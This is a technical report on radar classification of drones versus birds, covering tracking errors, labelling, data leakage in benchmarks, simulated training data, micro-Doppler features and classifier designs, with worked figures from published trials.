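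Swapping the identities of two tracks can do more harm than breaking a track. Suppose a drone crosses paths with a gull and the tracker swaps their identities after ten looks. If each look at the gull had halved its odds of being a drone, the drone inherits odds of about 1 to 4 million and needs 26 more looks to reach 90%, ten more than a new track would. A classifier that averages only recent scores recovers sooner, but it also discards useful evidence sooner.

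When two objects merge into one track, the classifier receives a mixture, such as a bird's speed with a drone's rotor signal. If both objects are drones, it raises at most one alert. When a track is false, the classifier has to label an object that isn't there, and every available label is wrong unless its training included false tracks as a separate class. The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense* cites unnamed sources who traced an alert over the US capital to a false "mirror track" of a harmless aircraft, compounded by human error. It does not attribute the alert to a learned classifier.

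### Filtering early or passing more on

Lowering the detection threshold is the simplest way to lose fewer targets, but it extends the range only slightly and adds many noise plots to process. In the earlier example with 16 neighbouring cells, raising the false-alarm probability from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand lowers the threshold from about 12.5 to 8.6 times the background. By the fourth-power relation, that extends the range by about 10%, while a radar testing a million cells produces 1,000 noise plots per update instead of 100.

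Other methods delay the decision. Westerkam and Pedersen combine tracking with data association, the step that decides which plots belong to a track. Their algorithm gives each plot a probability of having come from the target:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta-\alpha)/2}}$$

Here α measures how badly the plot fits the predicted path, and β how badly it fits the usual pattern of false alarms. A plot with β four units above α gets a probability of 0.88 and counts heavily toward the track, while a plot that fits the path poorly counts for little. The algorithm never has to accept or reject a plot outright. In simulations it outperformed two established trackers over a wide range of detection probabilities. The simulations had a single target and one plot a second, so they could not test for swaps or merges.

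Track-before-detect goes further by working on the raw signal. Westerkam and colleagues' method did well on synthetic scenes, so it may follow a faint drone that an ordinary tracker would lose. However, their signal model leaves out Doppler shift, so a classifier would still need a separate source for the rotor signal.

Lydeard and colleagues combined tracking with classification by giving their tracker a motion model for each class, for example one for slow, agile objects and another for fast, steady ones. When one class's model predicts the next plots better, the tracker raises the probability of that class and gives that model's predictions more weight. An added step, called revival, checks whether a new track continues one that ended moments earlier.

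They tested it on 100 simulated data sets and on Gamekeeper recordings from six live trials. The trials used five types of drone under 5 kilograms at five semi-urban sites. They thinned the recordings to one update every 2.22 seconds and used only two-dimensional positions. The break score in the table is the ratio of breaks to tracked flight time, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Tracker | Flight time tracked, simulated | Flight time tracked, real | Break score, real |
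|---|---|---|---|
| New tracker with revival | 99% | 86% | 22.4 |
| New tracker without revival | 99% | 86% | 32.5 |
| DiGiT, an earlier flexible tracker | 85% | 90% | 37.0 |
| Gaussian-mixture PHD filter | 92% | 77% | 32.0 |
| Message passing, constant velocity | 98% | 65% | 52.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 97% | 82% | 56.6 |

Revival cut breaks by 31% on the real recordings and 15% in simulation. The simulated results are a poor guide to the real ones. Message passing fell from 98% in simulation to 65% on the real recordings, while DiGiT, the worst in simulation, tracked the real drones for longest. The simulated data also followed the new tracker's assumptions, which gave that tracker an advantage.

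It is not known whether fewer track breaks improve classification. In simulation, the classification error was the same with and without revival, and the real trials did not measure it. The trials also could not measure how often revival joined the tracks of two different birds, because only the drones carried position recorders. A wrong join has the same effect as a swap, so a buyer should ask how often each happens.

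Ahmad and colleagues note that "recognise-before-detect" often refers to rule-based pruning of plots, although the term sounds like a more ambitious form of this idea. A learned model could do that pruning instead, dropping the least likely plots only when the tracker nears its capacity. This seems a sensible compromise for sites that cannot process the raw signal, but the model would still need training examples of slow, faint and unusual targets.

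### Checking the discarded data

A site should log how many plots each filter removes and the settings in force at the time. NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023) found that poor calibration and a lack of sensor metadata and baseline data hampered the analysis of unexplained sightings. A count of discarded plots would be hard to analyze for much the same reason if the filter settings were not recorded with it.

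The site should also keep a random sample of the discarded plots for people to examine, but a sample with no targets does not rule out a missed drone. If reviewers check 3,000 plots and find no target, up to one in 1,000 discarded plots could still come from targets, at 95% confidence. A filter that discards a million plots an hour could then be removing 1,000 target plots an hour, enough to account for a drone in view for four and a half minutes on a radar that updates every 0.27 seconds. Reviewers should therefore also sample plots that only just failed a filter, or that line up along a plausible path.

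Flying a drone with a GPS recorder gives a more direct answer, because engineers can work out where each plot should have appeared and find the stage where it was lost. They can then replay the radar recording with one filter relaxed at a time, and compare the extra seconds of drone track with the extra false tracks. Replaying a recording from a day without drones in the same way shows how many false alarms per hour each change adds. These tests need data recorded before the filters, which a radar that stores only confirmed tracks cannot supply.

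## Collecting training data and labels

A model can learn from a track only if someone knows what the object was. Engineers can easily label test drones from their GPS logs, but almost all tracks come from objects such as birds, cars and foreign aircraft, which carry no logger that the engineers can read. As a result, few of the many recorded tracks have labels.

### Ways to label everything else

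| Method | What it can label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Objects close enough to see | Leaves out distant, small and night-time objects |
| Tagged or trained birds | A few species, for minutes at a time | Trained birds may not fly like wild ones |
| Observers in the field | Wild birds, sometimes by species | The observer and the radar may have followed different birds |
| Transponder data | Aircraft and ships that broadcast their identity | Missing or wrong broadcasts |
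| Expert judgement | Any recorded track or image | An unusual object gets the label of whatever it resembles |
| Assuming every other track is harmless | Everything | An unannounced drone counts as harmless |

Tagged birds give the most certain labels, but very few. *The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification* (Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which handlers flew four GPS-tagged birds of prey near a radar at Cranfield Airport. Two falcons had been trained to chase a small drone built to look like a crow, a kite flew low from one handler to another, and a buzzard-eagle circled up to about 200 metres. The trial produced 18 minutes of labelled flight. The team also released tagged homing pigeons in Birmingham. They circled and then flew home, typically leaving the radar's view within a few minutes. These flights don't include other kinds of behaviour,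 such as that of gulls over a landfill site.

To label tracks of wild birds, the same team had an observer watch an imaginary line to a landmark and note the time, direction, distance and height of each bird that crossed it. The researchers then searched for a track that crossed the line at the same time and in the same direction. If two birds cross together, the label can end up on the wrong track.

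Ahmad and colleagues mention cameras and secondary radar, which queries aircraft transponders, as further but costly options. Broadcast identities are not always reliable. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong labels remain a significant problem in collections of ship images that rely on ship-tracking data.

The easiest way to label tracks is to treat every track that does not match the test drone as a non-drone, as Ahmad and colleagues did in their trials. This is nearly always correct, but if someone else's drone flies past and the classifier flags it, the test wrongly counts a false alarm. At a site with a true rate of one false alarm a day, one such drone a day would double the measured rate. In training, the same mistake gives the model an example of a drone labelled as a non-drone.

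### How a data set can flatter a model

A model's test score can be misleading, even when the labels are correct, if information about the test examples reaches the model during training. Engineers call this data leakage, and splitting the data randomly into training and test sets is a common cause.

Suppose a team flies a drone 40 times for three minutes and cuts each recording into 30 images of six seconds. A program then assigns 70% of all the images to training and 30% to testing at random. Of the 30 images from flight 17, about 21 go into training and nine into the test. For a test image from the middle of the flight, the chance that the image just before or just after it is in the training set is

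$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$$

All 30 images show the same drone in the same wind against the same buildings, so the model can label the nine test images correctly by recognising features specific to that afternoon's flight. If it correctly labels 98% of images from flights it has seen and 75% of images from new flights, the random split will give a score of 98%.

The remedy is to assign whole flights to either training or testing. In this case, using 28 flights for training and 12 for testing would give a score of about 75%. Even this figure is rough, because the 360 test images come from only 12 independent flights. If the model failed completely on one of those flights, the score would fall by about eight percentage points.

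Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, compared two ways of splitting DroneRF, a public collection of drone radio signals, into training and test data. The task was to tell two drone models apart, with four recordings of each. With a random split of short segments, the F1 score, averaged over the two models, was 0.74. When Shulman held out each whole recording in turn, it fell to 0.46, no better than guessing. The error margin around 0.46 is too narrow because it comes from resampling individual segments, and the test had only eight recordings.

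Interference and the signal's path to the receiver differ from one recording to the next, and a model can use those differences to recognise the recording. Shulman shows that this is easiest when there are few recordings and many measured features. With R recordings of each of two classes and d features, a simple linear rule can usually sort the recordings by label while

$$2R \lesssim d$$

In a simulation with eight recordings per class and 20 features, the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%. Measured accuracy was 99.5% with a random split and 51.5% when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets.

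Leakage does less damage when the task is easier and there are more recordings. In *EchoHawk*, Shulman (2026) examined a sound collection whose 1,332 drone files came from only 257 recording sessions. With the false-alarm rate on other sounds set at 5%, the miss rate was 6.3% under a random split and about twice that, 12.5%, when no session appeared in both the training and test data.

A team should record at several sites and in several seasons, then hold out one whole site and a later period for testing. Splitting the data by flight is not enough if every flight took place at one airfield in June, because the model may have learned that airfield's clutter and its training data will not include the autumn bird migration.

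A test also overstates a model's performance if it has too few harmless examples that resemble targets. The harmless examples in the drone-sound collection are everyday noises and spoken words. When training and test clips came from separate sessions, a basic classifier scored a drone clip higher than one of these harmless clips in about 97% of random pairs. In Shulman's simulated test against vehicles with overlapping engine tones, the figure was about 92%, although some of that drop may come from weaker signals. A radar team can seek out bird flocks, roof fans and busy roads, and add tracks that earlier versions of the classifier wrongly flagged. It should also split these tracks between training and test sets by site and date, or they will leak in the same way.

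### The Birmingham trials

The University of Birmingham ran one of the better-documented data collections over two years, using two radars about 180 metres apart on campus rooftops overlooking the city. *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) reports fourteen drone campaigns at different locations and times of year, in weather from calm to light rain and 17-knot winds. The pilots flew loops in both directions at 60, 80 and 100 metres where the view allowed.

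About 3% of the bird data came from tagged birds. For the rest, the researchers filtered radar tracks by duration and height to select suspected birds, then inspected the spectrograms (images of the echo's frequencies over time) to exclude tracking errors. Atkinson and colleagues give the resulting image counts. Each image covers about five seconds.

| Class | Training flights | Training images | Test flights | Test images |
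|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with GPS tags | 0 | 0 | 3 | 137 |
| Birds picked from radar tracks | 321 | 3,625 | 143 | 1,681 |
| DJI Inspire 2 | 46 | 1,444 | 19 | 612 |
| DJI Matrice 300 | 29 | 1,058 | 19 | 671 |
| DJI Mini 2 | 40 | 1,129 | 19 | 531 |

The classifier labelled 90% of the birds and 90% of the drones correctly. The drone figure is based on GPS logs, but 92% of the bird images in the test came from birds that the team had picked from radar tracks, mostly without confirmation. If 5% of the bird labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 95% on birds. This selection may also have excluded birds with unusual tracks, which would make the test easier than normal operation.

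The team kept each flight within one set, which prevents the worst leakage. But it divided the flights at random, and campaigns averaged about 13 flights, many along the same loop. Most test flights therefore probably had a similar flight in the training set from the same place and day. Holding out whole campaigns would have been a stricter test. The two larger drones also followed programmed waypoints, so steady, repeated paths may be more common in the tracks labelled "drone" than among drones in actual use.

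The collection later grew to 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks, still from one city (White, 2024, *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*).

### Two public sets of vehicle images

SAR researchers have relied for decades on MSTAR, a set of images the US military collected in the 1990s. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. In the table, the depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, and azimuth is the side from which it images the vehicle.

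| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1995 | 2025 |
| Classes | 10 military vehicle types | 40 civilian vehicle types |
| Images | 14,557 | 97,375 |
| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Azimuth spacing | About 1° | 5° in the city, 30° elsewhere |
| Scenes | Grassland | City, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Vehicle position | Centre of the image | Random offset |

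Liu and colleagues say ATRNet-STAR has 194,324 images. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this figure counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. About three quarters of the images come from the city and factory scenes, and only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in woodland or on bare soil.

MSTAR's standard test uses 3,671 images taken at a 17° depression angle for training and 3,203 taken at 15° for testing. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that both sets show the same vehicles in the same configuration, at the same positions and at almost identical azimuths. Models score about 99% on this test. When Shaya blanked out everything except a thin frame of the field around the vehicle, a network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Automatic Target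 Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, had already listed the background as a major flaw, yet Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of studies in the field still use MSTAR. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that the task is artificially easy because each image shows a single, centred vehicle.

ATRNet-STAR is more varied, but its basic test divides the images 70/30 at random. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientations in which the waves leave and return), so nearly every image has three others of the same view. If the program assigned each image separately, about 97% of test images have at least one of those three in the training set. The polarisations are similar enough that a network Liu and colleagues trained on one recognised 83% of the images in the other three.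 The data set also has official splits by scene and by angle, on which accuracy is far lower, and a buyer should ask for those results.

Eight people collected the data over six months, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months marking the vehicles, using ordinary photographs and records of each vehicle's position. They could not label some heavily obscured vehicles, so the dataset underrepresents the hardest cases.

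### What simulation can supply

A simulator knows what it has drawn, so its labels cost nothing. White and colleagues simulated drone echoes by treating each rotor blade as a thin wire and calculating how its distance from the radar changes as it turns. They then added three parts together:

$$X(t) = S_{body}\,b(t) + S_{blade}\,r(t) + n(t)$$

Here b is the echo from the drone's body, r is the echo from its rotors, and n is a real background recording. The two factors S set the strengths of the two echoes. The team replaced the training images of the two large drones with simulated ones and tested the classifier on real recordings.

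| Training data | Accuracy | Drones recognised | Birds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.7% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, with recorded motor speeds | 86.6% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Simulated, with one fixed speed | 84.4% | 74.3% | 94.5% |

With the best simulation, accuracy fell by only three points, but the share of drone images mistaken for birds rose from 12% to 20%. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulation copied the paths and motor speeds of real flights and the researchers tuned the echo strengths to match real data. The trial doesn't show that simulation can replace real data for a drone nobody has flown.

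SAR simulators need a three-dimensional model of each vehicle. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) used models from the internet to generate 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. A classifier trained only on these images scored 86% on real MSTAR images, and 87% after the team added 30 ground surfaces for each view. Earlier classifiers trained without real images reached 65% and 71%. The usual 99% on MSTAR is an unfair comparison, because simulated training images don't show the actual test vehicles or the field behind them.

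Some higher scores depend on unusually accurate vehicle models. Several methods reached almost 95% accuracy on SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs each real image with a simulated version. Its makers had matched the simulations closely to the actual vehicles. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable setting. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes such a close match as very unlikely in operations.

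### Why the most important classes have the fewest examples

A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the ground, the position of its turret and doors, and whether it carries external fuel tanks. Covering every combination of 72 azimuths, four depression angles, five ground surfaces and eight configurations would take 11,520 images of a single vehicle. A research team could collect these images of a hired delivery van, but not of another country's missile launcher. Armed forces that have such images have good reason to keep them secret, and even MSTAR's public release is incomplete. All three drones in the Birmingham counts are commercial quadcopters, so a model trained on them has no example of an attack drone.

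Simulation is least helpful for the vehicles that most need it, because their models may be based on a few photographs or uncertain intelligence. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) imitate the resulting errors by randomly shifting a model's corner points before simulating its image.

Collecting more images of common vehicles can make a rare one harder to recognise. Shaya tested a network on ATRNet-STAR vehicles at a depression angle 45° from the nearest training angle. When no class had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most classes had them and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the better-documented classes. A network could similarly mistake a launcher with only a handful of training images for a well-documented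 truck, with little effect on overall accuracy. Developers should therefore report results for each class, and how many separate vehicles or flights those results are based on.

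## Choosing features and models

Rotor echoes are the measurement that best separates drones from birds, but they are often missing. In White's doctoral work on the Birmingham recordings, accuracy was above 98% for drones with visible rotor echoes but only about 90% for drones without them, an error rate roughly five times as high.

Ahmad and colleagues group the evidence into three types: micro-Doppler, the motion and reflectivity of the object's body, and long-term behaviour. Each becomes available at a different point in a track and fails for different reasons, so a team should work out which types it can rely on at its site before choosing a model.

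### What the rotors add to the echo

As a rotor turns, each blade tip moves toward the radar for half a turn and away from it for the other half. This adds Doppler shifts on both sides of the body's own. The largest shift is

$$f_{max} = \frac{2\,v_{tip}}{\lambda}, \qquad v_{tip} = 2\pi\,\ell\,f_{rot}$$

where ℓ is the blade length, f_rot the number of revolutions per second and λ the radar's wavelength. A 0.12-metre blade at 6,000 revolutions a minute has a tip speed of about 75 metres per second. At a wavelength of 0.23 metres, in the L band that Gamekeeper uses, the shift reaches about 660 hertz. At 0.03 metres it reaches about 5,000 hertz.

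The formula assumes that the tip moves straight toward the radar. If the radar is directly below a level rotor, the tips move only sideways relative to it and the shift disappears. The shift also shrinks when the transmitter and receiver are apart. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026), which uses 5G signals with a separate transmitter and receiver, multiplies the shift by cos(β/2), where β is the angle at the drone between the two stations. An angle of 120 degrees therefore halves the shift.

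The rotor energy falls into separate frequency lines. According to the model in Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues (2025), *Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms*, the spacing between lines equals the number of blades times the rotation rate. A two-bladed rotor at 100 revolutions per second therefore produces lines 200 hertz apart. Each side of the body's return has three lines at the longer wavelength and 25 at the shorter one. A radar needs about 5 milliseconds of continuous signal to separate them. A staring radar gets far more than that, but an antenna that turns once a second with a two-degree beam illuminates the drone for only 5.6 milliseconds per turn.

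A shorter wavelength adds detail to the pattern but does not always make it clearer. The energy spreads over more lines, and the outer lines blur because a drone's rotors turn at slightly different speeds. If their speeds differ by 5 revolutions per second, the 20th line is 200 hertz wide and overlaps its neighbours. Birds' wings beat far more slowly than rotors turn, but they also produce visible micro-Doppler at short wavelengths.

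Rotor echoes are typically 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the body's (a factor of about 30 to 100 in power), by Ahmad and colleagues' estimate, so they fade into the noise much sooner. By the fourth-power relation, for a difference of Δ decibels the ranges at which the two reach the same strength are in the ratio

$$\frac{R_{rotor}}{R_{body}} = 10^{-\Delta/40}$$

The rotors' detection range is 0.42 times the body's if their echo is 15 decibels weaker, and 0.32 times if it is 20 decibels weaker. A radar that can just detect the body at 5 kilometres can therefore detect the rotors only within about 1.6 to 2.1 kilometres. Making up 15 decibels would require observing for about 32 times as long, and rotors seldom hold a steady speed that long. Small plastic or carbon blades and blade guards weaken the signal further.

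The range at which a radar can identify a drone by its rotor lines depends on the radar and the drone, and a buyer should ask for it separately from the detection range. Mehta, Bolic and colleagues, in *Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, put the limit at 500 metres and say the method works only with metal rotors. Ahmad and colleagues show clear rotor lines from an Inspire 2 drone at 1.5 to 2 kilometres, so the 500-metre limit is too low for a sensitive staring radar.

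Beyond that limit, the errors tend to be missed drones. According to the University of Birmingham's *drone surveillance* page, smaller or more distant drones are more likely to be classed as birds. At closer range, objects such as roof fans and generators can cause false alarms because, like drones, they have rotating parts.

Even when a radar can't detect a drone's rotors, the echo from its body can help distinguish it from a bird. White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification*, measured how widely this echo spreads in frequency. In each spectrum, they found the strongest peak outside the ground clutter and marked where the power last stood 5 decibels above the average noise. Single drones had narrower, steadier peaks than single birds, and classification by width alone was about 83% accurate. Accuracy fell by up to 18 percentage points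 when the test included recordings with other birds nearby. The data for isolated targets included only ten drone flights. Nearly all the drones also flew within two kilometres of the radar, while the birds were spread across its whole view, so differences in signal strength may also have affected the result.

### Motion and reflectivity

Every track supplies speed, height and reflectivity, even when it contains no rotor echoes. Software can also calculate acceleration, the path's curvature and the steadiness of the body's Doppler shift. It usually summarises each feature over several updates, for instance as a mean and standard deviation, because single measurements are noisy.

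Changes in a target's motion can be more useful than typical values. Mehta and colleagues used a tracker that runs several motion models side by side, including constant velocity, constant acceleration and turns, and continually re-estimates how likely each one is. They measured how much those probabilities varied during a flight. Three pigeon flights scored between 0.50 and 0.62, and three drone flights between 0.32 and 0.45. Pigeons do turn more, but six flights is a very small sample, and a racing drone or one in gusty wind would probably score higher.

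The accuracy of these features depends on the tracker. If it smooths out sharp turns, a gull's path will look more like a drone's. Wind also affects measured speed, because radar measures speed over the ground. A gull flying at 12 metres per second with an 8-metre-per-second tailwind registers as 20. Some aircraft also move alike. *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) reports 96% accuracy on 300 unseen trajectories, but its scores for quadcopter and helicopter were sometimes about 51% and 49%, because both hover, climb and descend in similar ways.

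*UAV discrimination from birds using radar track information* (Tahmoush, 2023) reports a pilot project that used only track data and recognised more than 90% of both drones and other objects. This would be valuable on a radar that outputs only tracks, but an error rate near 10% is far too high for the error budgets discussed earlier.

### Patterns that take minutes to appear

Some drones fly paths that birds do not, such as straight legs between waypoints, hexagons or a racetrack-shaped circuit. Recognising such a pattern takes time. A circuit with two 600-metre straights and half-circles of 50 metres' radius is about 1.5 kilometres long, so a drone flying at 15 metres per second takes about 100 seconds to complete a lap. The repetition shows only on the second lap, which would be too late for an airport with two minutes' warning. Broken tracks can hide the pattern, and a drone that flies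 straight to its target does not produce one.

Long-term records of a place are easier to use. The system can require a higher score before it alerts along a motorway where most tracks are cars, or during bird migration. Ahmad and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions would weaken the classifier and that an adversary could exploit them. For example, a drone flying above the motorway would also need the higher score to trigger an alert.

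### A decision tree on track features

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. To build one, the training procedure starts with all the labelled tracks, tries many thresholds on every feature, and keeps the test that leaves the least mixed groups. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity,

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of drones in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one class.

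Mehta and colleagues' simulator provides an example. It drew birds' turn rates from a distribution with a mean of 0.3 radians per second and a spread of 0.15, and drones' from one with a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.02. Taking the spreads as standard deviations, a threshold of 0.1 would divide 100 birds and 100 drones like this:

| Group | Drones | Birds | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
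| Turn rate below 0.1 | 99 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Turn rate above 0.1 | 1 | 91 | 0.02 |

The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The procedure then searches for the next test inside each group, and stops when the groups are nearly pure or too small to divide. A new track passes through the tests to a final group, and its score is the share of drones among the training tracks in that group. An engineer can see which tests sent a gull to the wrong group.

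Mehta and colleagues report that a full decision tree classified 97% of simulated tracks correctly. A single threshold gets 95% of these tracks right, so the result is weak evidence about real birds. On real radar tracks cut into five-second pieces, the tree was right 83% of the time. Three quarters of those pieces came from drones, so labelling every piece "drone" would have been right 75% of the time.

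Boosted-tree models, such as the widely used XGBoost, add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They are usually more accurate than a single tree, but nobody can follow a decision through all the trees by hand.

### A convolutional network on spectrograms

A convolutional network learns its own features from an image. In White and colleagues' study, the software followed the track and collected the raw signal from whichever cell held the object. It used a Fourier transform to measure the power at each frequency in each block of 4,096 pulses, then placed 20 of the resulting spectra side by side to make a spectrogram covering about 5.5 seconds.

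The network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across that image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the image values beneath them and adds up the results, so a filter shaped like a short line gives a high value wherever the image contains a similar line. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, such as evenly spaced lines on both sides of a strong one, and the last layers turn those patterns into a score for each class.

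The team used AlexNet, a network already trained on photographs, and retrained only its last layers on 1,621 images from 93 flights. The retrained network then correctly labelled about 89% of 957 images from other flights, including recordings with several birds in view. The drones were a DJI Mini 2 and a Mavic 3, both small enough that their rotors often leave no visible trace.

A network can also work from a much shorter observation. Ahmad and colleagues describe one that takes a single spectrum, updates every 0.27 seconds and was trained only on simulated data. They compared it with an AlexNet-based network and a decision tree that used both rotor and motion features, using data from one flight of an Inspire 2 drone. All three recognised the drone reasonably well, but their scores varied with signal quality. A single flight is too little evidence to choose between them.

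### A sequence model on trajectories

A sequence model takes the plots of a track in order instead of averages over the whole track. Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *LSTM-Transformer Hybrid Network for UAV-Bird Classification Using Radar Track Information*, combined two designs. The first part, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), goes through the plots one by one and updates a set of stored numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old values to keep and how much of the new plot to add. The second part, a transformer, compares every moment with every other:

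$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes for each moment, and a_ij is the weight that moment j receives when the network updates its description of moment i. These weights let the network relate a turn at the start of a track to another 40 seconds later. The network then averages the descriptions of all the moments and computes a drone score from the result.

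The team trained on 80% of the 904 bird tracks and 80% of the 218 drone tracks from a search radar that supplied a plot every two seconds. With 30 plots, about a minute of flight, the hybrid model recognised 83 of 84 drone segments and mislabelled 6 of 337 bird segments. XGBoost, given five summaries of speed and heading, recognised 64% of the drones. With five plots, about ten seconds of flight, the hybrid model recognised just 56% of the drones.

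The advantage over simpler networks is less certain. An LSTM without the transformer also recognised 83 of the 84 drone segments and mislabelled 12 bird segments, so the improvement amounts to six segments. Three of the five inputs were direction, distance and height, which describe where the object is. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that flight restrictions limited the drone data to a narrow area, so the model may partly have learned where the test pilots flew.

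*Needle in a Haystack* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a different task, using a commercial 5G base station in Shanghai to track a DJI Mavic 3T among false objects caused by buildings, reflections and traffic. Its transformer needs much less time, deciding from six updates, or about 3.8 seconds. The system's F1 score was 95.6%, and no type of flight path appeared in both the training and test data. Two other learned methods scored 73% and 76%, but without the filters that came before the transformer. Those filters learned the usual noise in each 40-metre cube of air and checked whether an object's Doppler speed agreed with its change of position. They reduced the false objects from dozens per update to 2.6, and the transformer cut them to 0.04. The comparison therefore supports the whole system but doesn't show that a transformer is the best choice for its last stage.

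### Comparing the three

| | Decision tree | Network on spectrograms | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Summary figures for each track | Raw signal around the track | Ordered plots |
| Training data | Least, because engineers choose the features | 93 flights for White and colleagues, with a pretrained network | About 900 tracks for Jiang and colleagues |
| Time before a first score | 0.27 s with rotor features, 5 s or more for motion | 0.27 s for one spectrum, 5.5 s for an image | About 4 s to a minute |
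| Computing | Negligible | Highest | Moderate |
| Inspection | Every test is readable | A person can examine the image and test its parts | Difficult beyond plotting the track |

A classifier that updates quickly can still be slow to reach a decision. Ahmad and colleagues' experimental decision tree updated every 0.27 seconds, but across 25 trials it took an average of 9.15 seconds to classify a new drone track as a drone, partly because it averaged its scores over time.

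The computing power needed depends on how often the network runs. AlexNet needs roughly 0.7 billion multiplications per image. Classifying 300 tracks every 5.5 seconds, with one new image per track, takes about 38 billion multiplications a second, which an ordinary processor can handle. Updating every 0.27 seconds would take about 780 billion a second and probably require a graphics processor. Meng and colleagues' whole processing chain took 38 milliseconds per update on a desktop processor, well within the 640 milliseconds available.

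An engineer can inspect a spectrogram network by blanking out the rotor lines and checking whether the drone score falls. If it doesn't, the network is relying on something else. Retraining a sequence model without the position inputs would show how much it depended on location.

A site that has both rotor signals and motion data should probably use both. White and colleagues suggest using the width of the body's echo when no rotor signal is detectable, and a motion model could fill the same gap. When rotor evidence is missing, the software should record whether the object has no rotors or was too far away to tell.

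### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Labelled flights are scarce, but a site with 8,000 tracks an hour produces more than 1.3 million unlabelled tracks in a week. Self-supervised training can use these tracks by hiding part of each recording and having a network predict it. Engineers then need labels only to adapt the network to their own classes.

Most of the recent evidence for radar comes from other tasks. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) pretrains a network on raw radar spectra and reaches the best results on K-Radar and RADIal, two benchmarks for locating objects around a car. *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing* (2026) describes an earlier model, GRT, which was trained on a million blocks of radar data, all from one type of sensor. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) adapts image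 models to radar spectrograms of people moving and describes this as the first such use for recognising human activity.

None of this evidence covers drones several kilometres away, where the echo is much weaker. The closest evidence is White's thesis, which trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, on a modest amount of real and simulated radar data. The autoencoder outperformed a classifier pretrained on photographs and was easier to interpret. This supports pretraining on a site's own radar data, although a week of tracks will contain very few drones for the network to learn from.

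Commercial radars already use neural networks. In IO+'s *Robin Radar plays a cat-and-mouse game with smarter drones* (2026), the technology chief of the Dutch manufacturer Robin Radar says the company developed a micro-Doppler network in 2019 and updates radars remotely after retraining the network on new drones. The interview gives no error rates.

### Adding cameras, radio receivers and microphones

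A system can combine sensors by having them cue one another, by merging their separate scores, or by feeding their data into one model. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined odds follow the multiplication rule used earlier for repeated looks. At the site where only 19% of radar alerts are real, suppose a camera confirms 95% of drones and wrongly confirms 2% of other objects. Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 47.5 and raises the probability that an alert is real to about 92%. In practice the errors overlap, since both sensors can misclassify a distant gull gliding on stiff wings.

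The lack of a radio signal is only weak evidence that a track is harmless if many drones at the site fly in radio silence. Suppose a fusion model learned from hobby drones, 98% of which sent a detectable signal, and from harmless tracks, 5% of which had a signal nearby. When a track had no signal, the model would divide the odds that it was a drone by 47.5, exactly cancelling the camera's confirmation. If 40% of the drones at the site actually fly in radio silence, the right divisor is only about 2.4, and the model would greatly underestimate the odds that a silent track is a drone.

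*A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) notes that a drone's radio fingerprint can change with the receiver, the signal path and the surroundings. Its dataset therefore includes recordings of 26 drones made on different days and with different receivers.

The sensors must also observe the same object. A camera with a two-degree field of view covers a width of about 70 metres at two kilometres, enough to include a drone and several birds. Sound from 300 metres away takes almost a second to arrive, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 13 metres in that time. A fair test needs simultaneous recordings, which are rare. *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (2025) took its radar data from one collection and its video and sound from another, so it could not test whether data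 from one sensor could correct an error from another about the same drone.

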